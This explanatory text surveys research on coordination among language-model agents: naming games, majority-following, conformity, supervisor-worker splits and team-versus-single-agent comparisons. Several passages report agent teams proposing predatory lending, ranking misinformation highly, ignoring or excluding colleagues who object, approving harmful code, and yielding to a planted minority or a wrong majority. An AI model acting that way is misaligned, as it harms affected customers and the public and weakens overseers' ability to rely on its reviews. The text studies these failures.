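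To be useful, a global utility function would need weights that stay the same across decisions, so that an observer could learn them from past choices and predict new ones. In a market, the weights generally change, because a trader who loses a bet has less money and so less weight the next day. A market that is efficient every day may therefore maximise a different weighted sum of the traders' utilities each time. The weights stay fixed only if the traders agree at the start on what each will get in every eventuality, which is roughly what Wentworth's contracts lead to.

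The sum also counts only the agents someone chose to include. A criminal gang may divide what it takes from shopkeepers so efficiently that no member could gain without another losing, but the sum leaves out the shopkeepers' utilities.

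## How agents reach shared conventions without a leader

Some disagreements are easier to settle than a dispute over a server slot, because the agents only need to do the same thing and hardly care which. For example, if one accounts agent files invoices under the supplier's full name and another uses an abbreviation, invoices go missing, but either form would work if both agents used it. Management could impose a rule, but people often settle on a convention without one, and several research groups have tested whether AI agents can too.

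### The naming game

The standard experiment is the naming game, which researchers had already run with simple programs and with human volunteers. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with language models as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list, usually of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
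3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and the points.
5. The software picks another pair.

No agent sees what the group as a whole is doing. The prompt describes a game between two players who each want as many points as possible, and it doesn't mention a group. The agent must decide which name the first player should pick.

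An agent that chooses a name used by a fraction p of its possible partners can expect 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points, so the best choice is always the most common name. Each of the ten possible conventions is therefore an equilibrium, and equilibrium theory doesn't determine which one the group will reach, or whether it will reach any.

In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, groups of 24 agents quickly settled on a shared convention. The agents were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. At first most games failed and several names were about equally popular, but then one name became dominant. Groups using every model except Llama 2, the oldest, had a single convention by round 15. A round contains more games in a larger group, so that each agent plays about as often. Groups of 200 also reached consensus, at a similar speed, and so did groups that chose from all 26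 letters.

The agents' behaviour in their first few games helps explain this. In a version with two names, an agent that had just succeeded repeated its name about 99 per cent of the time, and one that had just failed switched about 97 per cent of the time. A name that gets slightly ahead by luck therefore produces more matches, and each match makes its users more likely to keep it.

Random pairing probably helps, because it keeps separate camps from forming. When agents played on fixed networks in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical run was down to three or fewer names after about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single name in that early phase.

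### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good names. The most frequent winners differed between models. The order of the list can't explain this, because the software shuffled it for every agent in every game.

Individual agents' existing preferences may explain some of the groups' choices. Given the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A, and A always won. But groups also favoured particular names when the agents had no measurable preference. In 10,000 first moves with the names Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is within the range of chance. By their third game, they chose it about 56 per cent of the time.

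The bias comes from how the model reacts to a mixed record. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then switched to Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would choose Q 85 per cent of the time, but the agent did so only 45 per cent of the time. This kind of bias appears only once an agent has a history, so developers will miss it if they test an agent only before it has interacted with others.

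### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name. Once the number of these committed agents passed a threshold, the whole group switched to that name. Smaller numbers produced only a mixture of names.

In comparable experiments with people, a convention was overturned once about a quarter of the group was committed to an alternative. For AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. It also depended on which name the group was using. Names that tended to win from a fresh start were harder to replace, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name even without any committed agents. There is therefore no general figure for how robust an AI convention is, and anyone relying on a convention would have to measure its robustness for the specific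 model and convention.

### Whether the agents already knew the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the behavior was emergent, because language models are trained on the literature on coordination games and might be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules and asked what the game resembled. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that play would converge.

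Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had described a game against one fixed partner, since every model they tested said, when asked, that it faced a single opponent. If agents kept using the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. Agents reproducing an outcome they already knew also shouldn't abandon an established convention when a few others keep using another name.

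That reply is fairly convincing about how the group reaches a convention, but less so about why the agents are willing to match each other. Barrie and Törnberg themselves noted that economics students play coordination games differently from other people. Whether agents learned to match from textbooks makes little difference to a company that wants them to agree on a file name.

A more practical worry is that the agents may agree without interacting much. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game on open-weight models and found that conventions seemed to form with hardly any negotiation because the agents favoured the same name from the start. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of eight models still reached a convention but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth became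 unreliable. Agents built on one model may coordinate easily because they are near-copies of each other, and this advantage could shrink in a group that mixes models from several companies.

Across 9,115 runs of five social experiments, Bin Tareaf rated only one finding, convention formation, as robust. But one model stopped forming conventions when its character description was written as a table instead of a sentence.

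### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied what happens when each agent sees everyone. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z, with the group evenly divided. The software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others and their current options, and asks which option it wants to support. The agent earns no points and has no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask for agreement.

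Let m be the number of agents holding the first option minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. If a share s holds the first option, m = 2s − 1, so m runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 at an even split. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first option closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align with one another. The number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the more popular option. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority. Nine of the ten models fitted the formula and differed only in β. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

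The table applies the formula to a large group in which 60 per cent currently hold the first option.

| Majority force β | Chance that an agent chooses the first option | Share that eventually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% |

At β = 1, an agent that sees a 60 per cent majority joins it about 60 per cent of the time, so a small lead stays about the same. Leads shrink when β is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

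Unanimity needs more than that. In a group that nearly agrees, each agent the software picks still chooses the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has roughly N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls to one when

β = ½ ln N.

Above that threshold, the last dissenter soon adopts the convention by chance. Below it, many agents would have to switch to it at the same time, so the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

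As the list of agents gets longer, the threshold rises and, for most models, the force β falls. The critical group size is where the two meet. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so its critical size is unknown.

Direct simulations were consistent with this. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A group of 150 Llama 3 agents also failed to agree. The software split it along the lines of disagreement and let the parts try again, and the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. The evidence for the largest group is thin because the coordination time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

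Critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia compared these critical sizes with the size of informal human groups in the version published in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Such human groups are usually estimated at 150 to 300 people. The comparison is loose because the human figure describes how many relationships a person can keep up, while the agents only read a list of letters.

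### A limit on counting

Later work suggests that the critical size mostly reflects how well a model reads a long list. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on newer models and found that the majority force of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 didn't weaken as groups grew. GPT-4o's did, but when Itkin added the tally of each option to the prompt, the model followed the majority equally well at every size.

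De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation because the models did well on simple counting tasks of the same length. Itkin also found that GPT-4o could name the more common option when asked directly. Both results make sense if the model can count but often doesn't when asked only which option it would support.

Itkin's claim that some models have no limit on group size depends on how consensus is defined. Itkin counts a lasting majority, which requires only β > 1, whereas De Marzo and colleagues required unanimity. DeepSeek's chat model, with a steady β of about 1.9, has no limit by Itkin's standard, but its limit for unanimity is about 45 agents. In a larger group, around 3 per cent of agents would dissent at any time, which would hardly matter for a vote but would matter for a ledger in which every entry must use the same date format.

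The formula also assumes that every agent sees the whole group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies social networks of 1,000 agents built on a small Mistral model, where each agent saw only how many of its contacts had shared a post. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 almost never shared the post. With 20 out of 100, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based on the proportion alone were wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. A single majority force for each model is therefore not enough to predict what a group will do when agents see only their contacts.

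### How group size changes the outcome

Size can also change which option a group chooses. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, returned to the naming game with two words and agents that remembered five games. An agent could have only 1,365 different records of past games, so the researchers worked out how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every record. They could then simulate groups of any size without calling the models again.

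In experiments using word pairs with a social meaning, interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways. Sometimes a group exaggerated its members' existing preference, and sometimes it developed a preference when its members had none. In other cases, the group reversed its members' preference. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

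Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "African" and "White", the probability that a group settled on "African" rose with its size:

| Agents | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can make either word the convention. In a large group, chance averages out and the model's slight asymmetries decide the result every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never settled on a word. A pilot with ten agents may therefore mislead us about how a deployment with a thousand will behave, even with the same model, prompt and task.

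Flint and colleagues call these shifts "collective misalignment", meaning that the group departs from its members' own preferences. They explicitly distinguish this from a conflict with human values.

### Stable agreement on the disfavoured option

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to the question of values. They gave agents opposing positions on 100 mostly political and social topics and added a term h for the model's own leaning:

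P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

When β is above 1 and h is small enough, the group has two stable states, and in one of them most agents support the position that they would not have chosen from an even start. The condition is

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2 the right-hand side is about 0.27. When the others are evenly split, an agent with a leaning of that size behaves as if 63 per cent of them agreed with it. A large enough majority for the opposite convention can still keep such agents following that convention indefinitely.

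Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90 per cent of the agents started in favour of biological sex classification, nearly every group kept that position. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split, because the model's bias towards it was too strong for an opposing majority to overcome. Groups could settle on either position, depending on the starting split, for over 60 per cent of the topics with Gemma, about 60 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 Mini.

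An outsider can exploit agents' tendency to follow the majority. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50, waited until the group had switched, then removed them. The group kept its new position even though the agents had no memory, because each new decision depended on a list that now showed the new majority. For some topics, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group were enough to cause a lasting switch, but on renewable energy even 225 had no lasting effect.

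Tests of single agents would miss the problem, because each agent in such a group would still give its usual answer when questioned alone. But the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents would adopt harmful values, since "misaligned" here means contrary to what the group does from an even start, and the topics included cats versus dogs. The energy example suggests that a strong enough leaning protects a group, and developers could measure whether safety training produces such a leaning.

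Agents also conform on questions of fact. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models judged simple pictures, for example by choosing which of two lines matched a third in length. The models were always right when they answered alone, but when they were told that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, especially if the group was said to consist of scientists or judges. This is a serious weakness in a problem detector, which is useful only if it reports an error that everyone else has missed.

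### When the agents want different outcomes

The agents in these experiments had no conflicting interests. In the majority-following studies, they had nothing to gain or lose. In the naming game, both players always receive the same points, so it is a potential game in which Φ rises and falls with the group's total score.

De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents share goals, but Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) tested conflicting goals in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*. They placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. If the agents agreed unanimously, half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half would earn the reverse. Otherwise, no agent earned anything. Each agent saw only its neighbours' colours, and in some versions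 it could also send messages.

Six open-weight models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 per cent. People in similar experiments reached agreement in between 18 and 95 per cent of games, depending on the conditions. Jones and colleagues also tested ChatGPT 5.6-sol because its agents had coordinated without instruction in a security incident in 2026. It reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, or about 72 per cent.

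Network structure affected even the strongest model, ChatGPT. Its agents never reached agreement when they were split into nine tight clusters of four, with few links between clusters, and couldn't send messages. Letting them message their neighbours helped. The open models succeeded only when agents could message the whole network, and two of them then did at least as well as people.

ChatGPT's agents did better largely because they were more likely to give up their preferred colour when most of their neighbours had chosen the other. They also told one another more about what their neighbours were doing. Giving way makes sense when the alternative is to earn nothing, but an earlier experiment with people found that stubborn players tended to earn more. A company that tunes its agents to win for their owner may therefore make them worse at reaching agreement.

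The conflict in this game is also mild. The losing side still gets three-quarters of the winners' payoff, so a convention can last. No convention could last between the deception detector and the dishonest worker, because they are playing matching pennies, where one side gains only what the other loses.

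## Workers and supervisors

Conventions help agents do the same thing, but most organisations also need to divide work among their members. If two copies of a model both record the transport invoices, neither records the rent. Offices and agent software usually solve this with a supervisor that assigns the tasks.

### How a supervisor splits a task

In the accounts example, the supervisor begins with the whole request, including the invoices, the deadline and the company's rules, and writes a brief for each worker's part. A worker agent usually starts with an empty record, so it has only the brief and what it can find with its tools. It returns a result, often a short summary of many steps, and the supervisor joins the results it accepts into one set of accounts.

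Information can get lost when the supervisor condenses the request into a brief, and again when the worker condenses its work into a result. If the brief leaves out that a supplier has changed its bank details, even a capable worker may pay the wrong account. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information a "coordination tax". A single agent avoids it because every step can draw on one complete record.

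The classic argument for splitting work anyway is Simon's 1962 parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to take a call, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Tempus can lose almost a whole watch to a call, while Hora loses only the unit he is working on.

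If a call interrupts each step with probability p, the expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n parts is

[(1 − p)^(−n) − 1] / p.

Tempus has one assembly with n = 1,000. Hora has 111 assemblies with n = 10, because joining the first 100 takes 11 more.

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,170 |
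| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,050 | 1,110 |

With one call in every hundred steps, Hora is about 2,000 times as fast as Tempus. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) With one in ten thousand, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora's extra joining steps take more time than they save. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a call is a mistake that ruins everything since the last point it can safely return to. The parable suggests that splitting work helps unreliable agents most and that the benefit shrinks as agents improve.

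Hora's method also depends on units that hold together. Programmers can get similar stability by checking each piece before they build on it. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs that are verified to be correct, splits the work into subgoals for several agents. According to the paper, giving one such team more model calls was better than starting a second copy of the team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second copy became the better choice at about 22 calls.

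Many tasks don't divide this neatly. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents plan routes for robots that can collide with other agents' robots. Each agent plans its own part while a verifier scores every proposal against the current shared plan, and the system combines only proposals that don't interfere. Three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of a single agent that controlled all the robots. The method also adds corrections to each agent's objective to steer its proposals, and without them the same team rarely avoided collisions. Because the method is for agents that serve one plan with one score, agents with conflicting goals would first have to agree on the score.

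### Roles that nobody assigned

Most agent software assigns roles in the prompt, but a population without a common designer would have to find its own division of labour. This is hard for copies of one model because their similarity, which helped them agree on a name in the naming game, here leads them all to choose the same job. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the "symmetry trap". Making the agents' choices more random separates them but doesn't give them a division they all know. The paper proposes that each agent work out the whole division from a scene that everyone can see, then take the part that belongs to its own public role.

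In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied the problem with a guessing game. Each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 53 and ten agents always guess alike, they can reach 50 or 60 but never 53, so some of them must guess differently from the rest.

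Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules of the guessing game, the second added an invented character for each agent, and the third kept the characters and also told agents to think about what the others might do. The characters gave agents more consistent individual habits, such as guessing higher than the rest. Telling agents to think about the others strengthened these differences, and the agents' guesses reliably helped to predict the group's next error only under this third prompt.

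However, the more organised groups were not clearly better at the game, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl found that groups succeeded when their members both complemented each other and aligned with the group's goal, and that neither factor predicted success alone. The statistical evidence that the groups were more than collections of individuals is also fragile. On one of the main tests, about 3.5 per cent of groups passed at the 5 per cent significance level, no more than expected by chance, although the pooled results were highly significant. Riedl did not try to show that a group beats a single agent.

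Training can produce clearer roles than prompting. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports on seven agents that learned to play Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. Without any role labels, three agents became eaters that picked nearly 60 apples each, three became cleaners that picked none, and one hardly moved. The group had divided the work, although the cleaners would look useless if judged only by apples picked. In a cooking game, agents trained by the same method earned high rewards even though each had learned to do the whole job, so a good group score is poor evidence of organisation.

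In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT published SwarmWorld, a simulated world where agents coordinate through the things they build. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a reference entry on the work, describes hundreds of initially identical agents that write control programs for devices and leave the devices for others to use. A simulator then removes the agents and tests the devices under disturbances the agents never saw. Coordination through traces in a shared environment is called stigmergy, which biologists first described in termites. Agents in SwarmWorld mostly reused a technology because they had come across a working example, not because another agent had told them about it.

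Some agents became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators, and they changed roles as the stock of technology matured. The shared societies produced a wider and more resilient range of devices than the best of many agents working in isolation, but isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest device. Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of this as a "bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when the goal is to maintain a whole collection of technologies.

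Agents can use one another's work in this way even if nobody tells them that others exist. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave two agents half a calculation each. One might have to find the digit sum of 659838 and multiply it by the digit sum of a number that only the other agent had. Two more agents did unrelated sums. The prompt offered each agent a place to store intermediate results but did not mention that all four shared it. Both agents in the pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. This never happened when each agent had a private store.

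The effect depended on one ordinary sentence in the prompt telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. With that sentence, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 run out of 50, because they looked at the store only once, before anything was in it. A designer may therefore create or remove an organisation by accident. The experiment shows agents passing work to one another without a supervisor, but its designers had already divided the calculation.

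*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared assigned and self-chosen roles, using eight models and 25,000 tasks. The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents acted but let each choose its own role. It scored 14 per cent higher than central coordination and 44 per cent higher than complete freedom. Agents could presumably see what earlier ones had done, which breaks the symmetry between them. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, and some chose to sit out when they had nothing to add. Weaker models did better with a rigid structure, so the amount of supervision a team needs seems to depend on its members' abilities.

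*Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes about 30 agents that the security company Socket uses to maintain a tool for patching software packages. The agents have standing objectives, such as finding bugs or improving the automatic tests, but no supervisor assigns their daily work. Each starts on a schedule, reads the shared project page on GitHub, does one limited task and stops. Accepted changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35 as the company introduced the agents.

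These standing objectives can conflict. The agents made the automatic tests faster by moving the full end-to-end tests to a nightly run, so some faults were found only after other agents' changes had been merged. The agents also reported 95 per cent of the new issues, so a rising number of fixes partly reflects work they found themselves. At least 5.6 per cent of the fixes were wrong. People still approved nearly every change, although one reviewer approved 502 without asking for any alterations. The factory shows that agents with different objectives can do useful work without a supervisor, but human managers set those objectives and could stop the factory.

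### When a team beats a single agent

Comparisons between teams and single agents often favour the team because it uses more computing power. Kim and colleagues held the budget, tools and prompts constant across 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation. Teams performed anywhere from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent to 70 per cent worse.

The largest gain came under a central supervisor in financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a problem separately. Agents that exchanged findings as equals did 9.2 per cent better at web research. In a planning game where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The team had to divide a fixed budget between thinking and messages, and no member kept track of the whole plan.

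Supervisors also limited the spread of mistakes. By one measure, teams whose members worked alone and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The coordinator could catch errors before they reached the final product.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. We would expect this from the watchmakers example, because a more reliable agent has fewer interruptions to guard against. The figure is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. The model was much better at predicting which form of organisation would work best, and was right for 87 per cent of the held-out task configurations.

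A team also has to justify its cost over a single agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that an agent with a library of written skills could come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process and companies pay for. The agent chose skills badly once the library held too many similar ones, and sorting them into a hierarchy helped. Adding agents to a team does not always help either. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once teams grew past their best size, and teams of small models consistently gained nothing.

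*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for teams. Identical agents shared a directory, where they claimed different approaches and recorded scores, failures and useful code. They had no supervisor or assigned roles, but their detailed prompt included instructions to pursue distinct ideas and to adopt another agent's approach only when it was clearly better.

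On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players must discover, five communicating Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved as many games as the best of 33 independent ones. In one game, 64 single agents all failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts. The overall solve rate was still only 8 per cent, but a single Sonnet agent solved fewer than 1 per cent, which fits the pattern that teams help most where individuals are weak. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games.

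Another task was to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score barely changed. A second agent read the suggestion and wrote a faster version, and a third extended the rule to count the rectangle's walls. The team's score of 0.945 beat the previous record of 0.894. Isolated agents could not have combined their work this way. That may explain why sharing improved even the single best result, a measure on which SwarmWorld's societies had little advantage. Park and colleagues' agents also had a score they could use to decide which ideas to keep.

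That score matters more than the absence of a supervisor. On programming tasks without reliable feedback on intermediate results, two communicating agents did no better than two independent attempts. Teams also needed enough computing to make up for what communication used. When five agents had to share the computing allotted to one, they did worse than that agent alone. Nobody directed Park's agents, but they all tried to raise the same number, which comes close to a global utility function. Agents that disagreed about what counted as progress would have found the shared record harder to use.

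*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that when each agent holds a fact the others need, no number of independent attempts can replace communication, though every message still uses tokens that agents could have spent on the task. The existing measurements also leave out much everyday work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that in all the benchmarks behind the 45 per cent figure, agents worked on a task without a user, while many commercial agents work with a customer throughout.

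### More effective and less ethical

A team of AI agents can also do better than a single agent on the measure its client cares about and worse on others. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 for both, so a difference in models could not explain the results.

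A simulated consultancy worked on ten tasks. Its managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. Each task was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits and reported that poorer customers and some minorities brought in the most money through fees and repeated refinancing. AI graders scored each proposal on its business value and its adherence to principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave.

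The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several programmers. The manager split the job into tickets, and the programmers approved one another's work. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so missing cases saved money. For these tasks, the researchers could run the finished programs and count the false stories they recommended and the sepsis cases they missed.

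On average, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The difference was large in the lending task, where Shen and colleagues report in their summary that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial education instead. The organisation proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and encouraging them to refinance, along with paperwork to defend the plan to regulators.

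Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores. But refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in the consultancy tasks, so the single agents' proposals were also less harmful when they did what the client asked.

To check the AI graders, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing what had written them. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, so that cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the AI graders. The raters therefore also scored the single agents higher, but by a somewhat smaller margin. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public, so the ratings don't show how far people would agree with one another or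 with specialists.

### Lost constraints and ignored objections

Transcripts pointed to two causes, one of which was the division of labour. A manager that split the task gave each worker a narrow problem, and any constraint the manager left out of the brief tended to disappear. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned web searches or financial projections just did those tasks. An agent working alone saw the whole request and almost always considered its ethics.

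In one run of the news task, the team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote a formula that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent in the corresponding run. The formula would have made sense for choosing which articles to send to a fact-checker, so the agent may have misunderstood what the list was for. The team's recommendations attracted more views than the single agent's, 4.1 million against 2.7 million, so a manager who looked only at views would have considered them a success.

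The other cause was that objections didn't spread through the team. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored them, and some of those others then left the objectors out of later messages. An agent that refused to take part also dropped out of the conversation, so the final author mostly received contributions from agents that had gone along. A refusal would have stopped the proposal if a single agent had been writing it, but in the team it only removed one contributor.

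Other agents raised concerns but still helped, adding warnings or a compliance plan to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it, perhaps because their training to be helpful extended to requests from colleagues. Reviewers on the software team were no stricter, and tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket without comparing it with their own work. One programmer wrote a fairly balanced ranking method, then approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is somebody else's job.

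These agents worked towards a common goal, so conflict cannot explain the failure. Simon's playground officials had a similar problem when each turned a shared but vague aim into a narrower one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the broader point that a group may lack the safety properties of its members.

Reorganising the consultancy made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups, hub-based groups and random networks. They also varied the mix of roles, the connections between agents and the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics. That share affected the results most. The best combinations of business and ethics scores came from organisations where all the agents had such prompts or none did. Adding a few of these agents to an ordinary team made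 its proposals less ethical without a matching gain for the client. This is discouraging for a society of agents with conflicting goals, although the experiment gave the agents no rules for settling their differences.

### How much depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much the organisations' scores differed from those of single agents.

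| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The ethical gap almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, so working in a team does not inevitably cause it. But the business advantage almost vanished too, which suggests that much of the organisations' earlier success came from proposals that a more careful agent would not make. Two consultancy scenarios, on a car factory and an election, still produced occasional proposals with very low ethics scores.

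In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. This may be because a consultant can recognise a predatory loan, but each programmer may fail to see that several reasonable-looking pieces of code will together promote false stories. Better training of individual agents would help more with predatory loans than with false stories.

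Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations, and its single agents were at least as effective as its organisations. GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails properly, and its organisations frequently did worse on business than its single agents. Since OpenAI had not trained these models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded GPT proposals against OpenAI's published specification. Differences then appeared in only some scenarios, including the lending one.

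All five models are now out of date, and other experiments from 2026 already use GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the sizes of the gaps may be a poor guide to current agents. The gaps are still worth measuring, because on the news task, a company that had tested Opus 4.5 only as a single agent would have seen a clear improvement and missed a gap that was as large as before.

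## Problem detectors

Calling an agent a reviewer achieves little by itself. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers approved harmful code. To find honest mistakes such as the 4,200-euro invoice entered twice, a problem detector needs evidence to check the work against, independence from the worker, a reporting channel that someone must answer, and the power to stop the work.

### What a detector needs

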